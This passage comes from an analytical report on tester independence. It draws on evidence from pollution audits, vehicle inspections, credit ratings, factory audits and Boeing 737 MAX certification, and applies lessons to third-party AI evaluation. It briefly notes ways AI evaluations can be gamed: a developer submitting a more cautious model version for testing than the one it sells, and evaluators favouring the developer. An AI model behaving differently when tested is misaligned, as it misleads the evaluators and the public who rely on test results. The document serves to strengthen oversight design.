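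A laboratory experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayhew and Pike, in *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?* (2004), set up an experimental market with managers, investors and auditors. When they moved the power to hire and fire auditors from the managers to the investors, auditors compromised their independence significantly less often and the market produced more value overall. The investors had reason to want accurate reports because they relied on them. Random assignment favours neither accurate nor lenient auditors.

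Sending more government inspectors did less to reduce pollution than changing the auditors' incentives. In a parallel trial, Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled inspections from two to four a year and found, in preliminary results, no significant fall in pollution. Their later paper *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) attributed much of this to the trial assigning the extra visits at random. When the board used its own judgement, it concentrated on the plants it suspected of extreme pollution. Random selection may therefore be a poor way to decide which companies need testing, though it may be a good way to choose who tests them.

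### The reform after the trial

The board's leadership approved the new system in 2012, but it took effect only in 2015 because the court that had created the old system had to agree to the change. Software now assigns auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's press release announcing the change, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, described double-checking of auditors' work as part of the new guidelines. Four years later, 3ie found that officials were still reading through the reports themselves and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. A former official said the board had adopted the feasible suggestions and kept the rest for later.

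Gujarat thus kept the assignment and the fixed fee but left out the repeat measurements that would show whether they were working. Without those measurements, someone reading a report on a screen cannot tell whether it is honest or invented. The trial provides no estimate of how this reduced package performs. Even the full package might weaken over time. Duflo and colleagues observed it for only two years and warned that back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

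The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh were even slower. They consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing, so their plants were still certifying their own compliance in 2019.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules, which call for random assignment of auditors and allow the government to bar those who falsify data. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. An auditor's duties under the rules also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project), which seems inconsistent with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) pointed out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. It also quoted a former head of Bihar's pollution board,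 who said that the authorities would still have to act on auditors' findings. Almost half of the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant.

The scheme has been slow to start. In March 2026 the government appointed the National Productivity Council to run it, and that June the council was still promising that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

### Lying and sincere bias

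Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their reports were false, because a firm that invents a reading for one plant and measures properly at the next, where someone may check, is doing so deliberately. But a tester can also favour its client while believing that its report is accurate.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), tested whether people who give biased assessments are lying or believe what they say. They compared what participants said publicly on behalf of a partisan with what they judged privately when they had a clear incentive to be objective. If they were lying, they should have dropped the bias in private. They mostly kept it, which suggests that they believed their biased assessments.

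An earlier article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002), describes two experiments that indicate the size of the effect. In one, participants read identical information about a company for sale, and some acted as auditors for the buyer or the seller. Even when offered money for a private estimate close to that of impartial experts, the sellers' auditors valued the company about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did. In the other, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. They were about 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them, though nobody's fee or career was at stake.

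Real experts doing paid work show the same tendency. Murrie and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. On a psychopathy checklist, which requires considerable judgement, the gap reached 0.85 standard deviations for one offender. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side had no influence. The gaps were smaller on a second instrument, which relies more on facts such as age and past convictions.

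The researchers had assigned each expert to a side, and the fee did not depend on the score. Murrie's experts therefore had something close to two of Gujarat's reforms, random assignment and fixed pay, yet many still favoured the side they believed had hired them. They may have hoped for more work, or thinking of one side as the client may have been enough to sway them. A randomly assigned AI evaluator could also favour the developer if it spends weeks with the developer's staff and regards the developer as its customer.

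The threat of a penalty works poorly against sincere bias. The honesty condition describes a tester who has found a fault and is deciding whether to hide it, but a sincerely biased tester doesn't think there is anything to hide. A larger penalty may make the tester more careful, which helps if it looks for evidence against its own view, but not if it only finds better arguments for its first impression.

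Disclosure has a different weakness, which is that the reader has to guess how large the bias is. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers paid more for high estimates suggested $20.16 when this incentive was hidden and $24.16 when it was disclosed. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for the higher suggestions. Some of the advisers whose incentive was disclosed probably exaggerated on purpose, perhaps because they felt it was fair to mislead someone who had been warned.

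Having people examine the evidence before they know whose side they are on seems to help more. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the papers from a lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to predict the judge's award. When they knew from the start who was plaintiff and who was defendant, their predictions differed by about $18,500. When they learned their roles only after reading the papers, the difference was about $6,900. An AI evaluator can hardly avoid knowing whose model it is testing, but the people who grade the model's answers could often do so without knowing.

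### How far AI evaluations resemble pollution readings

Gujarat's auditors were measuring chimney emissions, which have a true value and a numerical legal limit. A second technician with the same equipment could return to the same chimney and check whether the first had reported truthfully.

Some AI evaluations come close to this. The record of a hacking exercise shows whether the model retrieved the hidden flag, and a second evaluator can rerun the exercise. The second evaluator's job is in one respect easier than the back-checker's, because it can test exactly the same version of the model, while a factory's smoke changes from week to week. Companies can prepare for both kinds of test. Plants in Gujarat knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their filters that day, and a developer could submit a more cautious version of its model than the one it plans to sell.

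Estimates of the most a model can do are harder to check, since they depend on how well testers elicit the model's abilities. METR's figure for GPT-5.4 fell by more than half when its staff changed which successes they counted, though no one was dishonest. If a second team with the same access and budget gets far more out of a model, the first team's estimate was too low, but the gap doesn't show whether that team was lenient, unlucky or less skilled. Even if both teams get the same result, both may have stopped too early. Paying testers for accuracy would be risky here, because they could earn the money by predicting what the back-checker will find, including its mistakes.

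A verdict that a developer's safeguards are adequate, or that the remaining risk is acceptable, is more like a score on the psychopathy checklist in Murrie's experiment. No one can check such a verdict by repeating a measurement, and this is where a tester can most easily make an honest mistake in the developer's favour. A second opinion is still useful, as long as the second evaluator has no tie to the developer and hasn't seen the first verdict.

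AI testing also has far fewer cases. A team in Gujarat with a full load of 15 plants made 45 visits a year and could expect about nine back-checks. If each evaluation had the same one-in-five chance of a back-check, an evaluator that tests three models a year would have none in about half of all years. The lottery would also be weaker. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but if only three groups can run a particular AI test, a developer that knows them can stay on good terms with all three. Changing the evaluator every year would also waste much of what it had learned about the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. With so few models to test, it might be practical to back-check every evaluation, at least for the dangers that matter most.

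## What data from vehicle inspection, credit rating and auditing show

Regulators rarely let researchers decide who pays a tester, so trials like Gujarat's are rare. Most evidence comes from records of ordinary inspections, ratings and audits in which testers' incentives happened to differ between customers, places or years. These records cover millions of cases, but nobody assigned the incentives at random, so researchers have to rule out other reasons why the verdicts differed.

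### Car inspectors and the customers who come back

In the early 1990s, drivers in most of California had to get their cars' emissions certified every two years at private garages. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that inspectors tended to help cars pass, even though the garages also sold repairs to cars that failed. The paper compared the garages' results with those for similar cars that state officials stopped at random and tested at the roadside, with no consequences for the driver. It estimated that private inspectors cut the share of cars that failed from about 40% to about 20%. Inspectors could help a car pass by warming up the engine before the test or by being lenient about the equipment under the hood.

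The one exception was fairly new cars tested at new-car dealers, where a warranty covered emission repairs. These cars were no less likely to fail than in the state's tests, and their owners had little to gain from leniency. Chain stores and garages with many inspectors were also stricter than small independent garages, probably because each of their inspectors gained less by pleasing a customer. Some owners may have had their cars tuned up before a test they knew was coming, which could explain part of the gap between private and roadside tests. That would not easily explain why chains failed more cars than independent garages.

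*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) measured how much business a garage lost by failing cars, using tests at 29 firms in Fresno in 1992 and records of the same cars two years earlier. Among owners who used one of these firms both times, 72% returned to the same firm if their car had passed and 56% if it had failed. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a firm about $47 a month in inspection profit, more than the price of a typical inspection (about $29). The $47 is a rare measurement of R in the honesty condition, the future work that a tester loses by reporting a fault.

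Garages with high failure rates attracted fewer customers, even though regulators had kept those rates unpublished. This finding is less certain, because such garages may have been unpopular for other reasons, and 29 firms are too few to settle the question. The difference in how owners behaved after a pass and after a fail is better evidence. Hubbard also found no sign that owners whose cars had failed were switching to a different kind of garage, as they might if they had learned that the car needed a specialist.

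### More garages, more passes

If customers reward leniency, inspection stations should be more lenient where customers have more of them to choose from. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested this prediction using data from 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price.

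Each additional competing inspection station within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since 93% of cars passed, roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed because of the additional competitor. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

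Places with many garages differ from places with few, so Bennett and colleagues looked for stations and cars that competition should not affect. Some 442 stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The researchers also compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the codes stored in a car's computer, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks and newer cars with only one, so the trick was more likely to work on the older cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. That pattern is hard to explain without cheating, although the data don't identify any particular false pass.

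New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. The new stations had few regular customers, and 40% closed within a year. An AI evaluator looking for its first clients might face similar pressure.

This happened even though the state checked its inspectors. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits of stations, some undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. That is about one penalty for every 40 audits, which evidently left many stations willing to take the risk.

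### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the issuers of bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different incentives. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings before and after S&P's switch.

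When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the difference disappeared. The increase lowered the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points, a saving that Jiang and colleagues estimate at $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A general improvement in companies' finances would have raised Moody's ratings too, so it cannot explain why the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

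Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The proposed explanation is that issuers give the agencies they hire nonpublic information. An agency might well learn more from a paying client and also favour it, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, but their conclusions differ on whether the change made ratings worse.

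This matters for AI because evaluators also need private information from the companies they test. But they can also get it without being paid by those companies. METR, for example, has worked inside developers without taking a fee.

Charging investors doesn't remove bias either, since an investor who already owns a bond may want its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards their client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023), Lucas accepts that issuers inflate ratings by shopping around for them, but argues that ending this practice would not be enough to make ratings accurate.

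### The growth of a third agency

For decades Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of corporate bonds. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers, and its share of ratings in a typical industry grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s, but barely changed in air, rail and road transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences between industries to study how the two older agencies responded.

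Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher. Comparing each company with itself over time reduced this to about one in nine. The ratings also became less informative. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safer. The ratio was 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

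Becker and Milbourn think that ratings deteriorated as Fitch grew because competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. Shopping for favorable ratings was probably not the cause. Moody's and S&P rated practically every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer could not suppress a rating it disliked. Nor does the cause seem to be that Fitch grew in industries where defaults were hard to predict, since companies' accounts predicted default just as well in those industries.

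*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the question using a different method to correct for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The claim that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore much less certain than the New York result, for which Bennett and colleagues had millions of tests and a group of stations with no reason to compete.

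### Mortgage securities and the rules that followed

Issuers could shop for ratings much more easily with structured products, securities that banks built out of pools of mortgages or other loans. An agency could not rate these securities from public information, so an issuer could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding the details. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

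A housing crash would have hurt even honest ratings, so that figure doesn't show how much the agencies' incentives contributed. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) gives better evidence by comparing securities from large and small issuers, since an agency has more future business to lose by offending a large one. Among securities sold in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, those from large issuers later fell further in price than similarly rated ones from small issuers. Investors seem to have been partly aware of this risk, because they demanded higher yields from the large issuers at the start. Large issuers may also have sold worse loans, with flaws the agencies could not see. Still, the result fits the prediction by Bolton and colleagues that agencies are most lenient with their biggest customers.

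The rules that came after the crisis still let issuers pay for their own ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue and penalise rating agencies in the United States. Later regulations barred sales staff from taking part in ratings and required agencies to review the past work of analysts who left to join a company they had rated. In 2013 the European Union went further and required issuers to change agencies every four years, but only for securities built out of other structured securities, which were a small market by then.

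Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the act increased rating agencies' liability, the agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies appear to have protected themselves by being harsh. The study compared years before and after one law, during an unusual recovery, so the law may not be responsible for the whole change. More encouragingly, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share, although the agency DBRS seemed to win business in rating governments' debt by being relatively lenient.

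### Who pays for a factory audit

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and other breaches of a code of conduct. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits by one large firm at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

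Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid (about 5.9 per audit, compared with 6.5). They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the audit firm's courses found about one more violation, on average, than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. In this setting, a lack of training could therefore reduce the number of violations recorded by as much as having the factory pay. More years on the job also helped auditors find violations, though each extra year added less than the one before.

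Unannounced audits found only slightly more problems than announced ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is surprising because factories had several weeks' notice of the announced audits.

The 8% is small compared with the distortions in Gujarat, perhaps because the brand nearly always decided who would pay and every audit in the data came from the same firm. The study therefore measured the effect of payment largely without the effect of shopping for a lenient auditor. Short and colleagues also had no second measurement to show how many violations the auditors missed, and auditors under both arrangements may have missed most of them. The study mentions a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

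### Enron, and inspecting the auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and given up auditing.

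Andersen's conduct is hard to reconcile with the idea that the risk of losing other clients keeps a large auditor honest. Enron's fees were less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and the firm risked its entire business. But the people who handled the audit worked in Enron's Houston offices, and Enron was their main client. They had far less personally at stake in Andersen's reputation than the firm did.

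The Sarbanes-Oxley Act separated auditing from consulting and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The board selects some of a firm's audits, examines the working papers and publishes the failings it finds. It keeps criticisms of the firm's general quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

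Some of the best evidence on inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) comes from abroad. Foreign companies listed in the United States need auditors registered with the board, but for years some governments, including China's and several in Europe, did not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors in those countries with auditors the board could inspect. The inspectable auditors more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, although every company in the comparison had to meet US listing rules.

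### Changing the auditor

Compulsory rotation is meant to stop an auditor and a client from growing too comfortable with each other. It can mean changing the person in charge of the audit or changing the whole firm, and the evidence is more favorable to changing the person.

*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese records of the corrections auditors made to clients' draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The departing partner presumably knew that someone else would soon see the work, so rotation acted partly as a back-check. Factory auditors also report fewer violations when they return to a factory they have audited before, which suggests that bringing in a new auditor helps.

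A new audit firm has to learn the client's business from the beginning. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that audit quality there was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. The European Union nevertheless requires listed companies to change firms, generally after ten years, while the American board considered a similar rule in 2011 and dropped it. Short and colleagues note that every six years, California makes companies change the firms that verify their greenhouse gas emissions.

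Few organisations can test frontier AI models, so rotating the lead evaluator within an organisation would probably lose less knowledge than replacing the organisation.

### Where competition and reputation helped

Some studies find that markets keep experts honest. Rasch and Waibel (2015) used undercover checks of German garages by the country's automobile association and found that garages overcharged less when they faced more competition and more when they cared little about their reputation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that, across companies generally, firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but only where they faced real competition.

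These findings can be reconciled with those from New York's emissions tests. Garages compete to please customers in both cases, and whether that makes them honest depends on whether the customer is the one harmed. Drivers have a reason to leave a garage if they discover that it inflated a repair bill, but they have a reason to return to one that passes their dirty car, because other people breathe the exhaust. AI developers fall somewhere in between, since they want to hear about faults that would embarrass them in front of customers but may not want an outsider to document dangers to strangers.

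Reputation has also worked as a safeguard with some testers paid by the companies they examine. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Covitz and Harrison, who found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. They also cite a study of ratings of insurers, which became more informative when S&P entered a market where one agency had had a monopoly. Competition has also had good effects among analysts who recommend shares. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond may not mature until 20 years after its first rating.

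### How the data fit the theory and the experiments

In most of these markets, testers favoured whoever could bring them future business, as the honesty condition predicts. The effect was largest where customers could easily leave, as in California, and smaller where the tested company paid but had little control over who tested it. The outcomes are too different for a strict ranking, but the pattern suggests that the power to choose the tester matters more than the fee. The Gujarat trial could not separate the effects of choice and payment.

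The evidence on competition is mixed. Strausz concluded that honest certification tends towards a single certifier. The evidence from New York's garages fits that view, but the evidence from insurance ratings doesn't, and the evidence on Fitch is disputed. The models also tend to treat a tester's information as fixed. If companies tell more to testers they have hired, cutting the companies' payments to testers could make the testers more independent but less well informed, unless a rule or contract secures their access to information.

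The honesty condition implies that heavier penalties make testers more honest, but it leaves out testers who are unsure and can protect themselves by reporting faults that may not exist. This seems to have happened with corporate ratings after 2010. Having a second examiner check the work avoids some of this problem, because the examiner can catch false alarms as well as false passes.

However, few of these studies could compare testers' verdicts with the truth. Hubbard could use the state's roadside tests, and the rating studies could use later defaults, but most of the others had to infer honesty from how often testers reported a problem, which doesn't distinguish a strict tester from an accurate one.

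## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

After an aircraft accident, investigators can sometimes establish whether an approved design was safe, a check that most of those studies lacked. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019, another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing employees, acting on the FAA's behalf, had made many of the findings behind that decision.

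### From application to certificate

To sell a new airliner in the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design. The FAA first settles which regulations apply. The manufacturer then writes certification plans for showing, through analysis, laboratory work and test flights, that the design meets each regulation. It does this work itself and submits the results. Someone must then decide whether the evidence is sufficient, a step called finding compliance. The FAA issues the certificate once all the findings have been made. FAA specialists also decide how much extra training pilots will need. The factory needs separate approval, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers.

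For the MAX, Boeing applied to amend the original 737's certificate, which dated from 1967, instead of seeking a new one. This allowed the FAA to accept some features that it would not have allowed in a new design. For example, the agency let Boeing leave out a modern system for alerting the crew to faults after the company argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. This account comes from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the Transportation Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reached similar conclusions on the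 main points.

### Who employs the people who certify

Under delegated certification, the FAA lets private individuals or companies make some of its findings. For decades it appointed individual engineers, called designees, to examine designs and witness tests. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which was fully in place in 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company, which selects employees for a unit that acts for the FAA.

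Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. Boeing hired, paid, supervised and promoted them, and could dismiss them. The FAA could withdraw their authority to make findings but had no control over their salaries or careers at the company. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the designees and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer.

A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that individual designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought this check had disappeared. The threat of losing that livelihood was part of L, the term in the honesty condition for what a designee loses if caught in a false finding. Under the ODA, the rewards and penalties that mattered most to a designee came from the company whose product the designee was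 reviewing.

FAA rules require designees to act independently while performing a delegated task, and require the company to protect them from conflicting duties. But the inspector general found in 2021 that the ODA did not prevent such conflicts and that interference with designees remained a concern (AIN, *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA*, 2021). *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reported that some engineers had worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

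### Why the FAA delegates

A manufacturer has far more engineers than its regulator, and they know its aircraft better than any outsider. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA would have needed a far larger staff to do that work itself. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 42 to 45 employees, of whom 23 or 24 were engineers, so there were more than 60 designees for each engineer. Delegation was supposed to let this small staff concentrate on new and dangerous features while Boeing handled the routine ones. Regulators in other countries also delegate.

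The FAA could also point to a long safety record. US airlines had one passenger death on roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. That record makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in general, but it is weaker evidence for the ODA than it appears. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also keep flights safe, and many of the aircraft flying in those years were designed before the ODA existed. The count also covers only US airlines, so it would have stayed at one even if the MAX crashes had happened a few years earlier.

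### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, the sensor in use gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

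Boeing had an early warning in November 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing cited the result repeatedly in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but never gave it to the FAA. The House committee found that several designees knew about the result and that no rule specifically required them to report it.

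In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed what to call the MCAS software. They wrote in their notes that presenting it as new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and a designee agreed. Boeing later told the committee, accurately, that the staff had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but it left out their decision to describe the software differently to outsiders. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid more training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions to move to the MAX.

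Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. On 30 March 2016, managers at the company approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 degrees in the original design. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

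Meanwhile, the FAA increased the number of certification plans it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It initially kept responsibility for approving the safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one of them and delegated the approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it rejected another because some information needed correcting, but let Boeing's unit approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

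Boeing maintains that it told the FAA many times about the expanded MCAS software, and that FAA staff saw it operate during test flights. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned an international team of regulators, which found that some people at the agency knew some of the details. But the information had gone to separate groups, and Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to describe the change. The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have ordered a special review and found the danger.

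According to Claims Journal (2020), the inspector general's 2020 report said that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS. The following year, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA staff who reviewed the matter between the two crashes also drafted a report that found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. A tester can therefore follow every required step and still approve a product without understanding its most dangerous feature, which is perhaps the most worrying part of the case for anyone designing a testing regime.

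### Pressure on designees and on the FAA

In November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its designees. Of the more than 520 who took part, about 39% reported undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had encountered it more than once. Boeing's chief executive later stressed that 97% understood how to report such pressure. The survey also found that 29% were worried about the consequences of doing so. The designees mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role.

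FAA investigators had already found that some of Boeing's designees were representing the company's interests instead of the agency's, and in a 2015 settlement Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it failed to improve. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two further cases that included claims of undue pressure or interference, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Penalties of this size add very little to L, since even the full $36 million from the 2015 settlement would have been less than one day of Boeing's gross profit in 2018.

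Employees of the regulator also felt pressure. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated certification work inappropriately. In the department that certifies aircraft, the figure was 54%, and 56% believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. However, 69% of respondents were comfortable reporting safety concerns, so their views of the workplace were not uniformly negative.

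The House committee also documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Boeing did not pay these managers, so a public salary evidently does not remove every reason to please a company, especially if an agency's leaders see helping industry as part of their job.

After the crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the tests, even though the FAA was running them itself and under worldwide scrutiny.

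### Bad incentives, missing information and bad engineering

Several of the mistakes were engineering failures. MCAS depended on a single sensor, could activate repeatedly, and required pilots to react faster than Boeing's own test pilot had. A safer version that Boeing had used on a military tanker took readings from two sensors, did not activate repeatedly, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. A company can make such mistakes no matter how its certifier is paid, although a good certifier should catch them.

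The FAA failed to catch the problems largely because it lacked information. It did not have the simulator result, and the official who approved the change to the manual didn't know how the software had changed. Employing every designee directly would not by itself have fixed this, because FAA engineers would still have relied on Boeing for most of their facts.

Incentives help explain why the information was missing. Boeing stood to save money by making MCAS sound minor, and the designee who concurred in 2013 worked for Boeing. But one designee asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one questioned its repeated activation. Colleagues at Boeing did not resolve these concerns, and the 2016 concern never reached the FAA. The designees may have accepted the company's view that no rule had been broken, much as the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment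 came to favour the side that had hired them. The designees do not appear to have hidden a known fault for money.

The MAX case shows that expertise, legal duties and a long safety record were together not enough to prevent a disastrous approval. The surveys do not show that pressure caused any particular decision about MCAS, and two crashes cannot show how often Boeing's designees were wrong or whether FAA employees would have been wrong less often.

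### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers still choose candidates for their ODA units, but since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member who works on design. Companies may not stop designees from contacting the FAA, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. The act also extended legal protection to whistleblowers at manufacturers.

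Other provisions now require manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, which closely describes MCAS. Before it delegates findings on critical design features, the FAA must also examine the assumptions about how pilots will behave. These duties seem to address the MAX failure more directly than the new rules on appointments, because a designee could previously withhold an alarming test result without breaking any rule.

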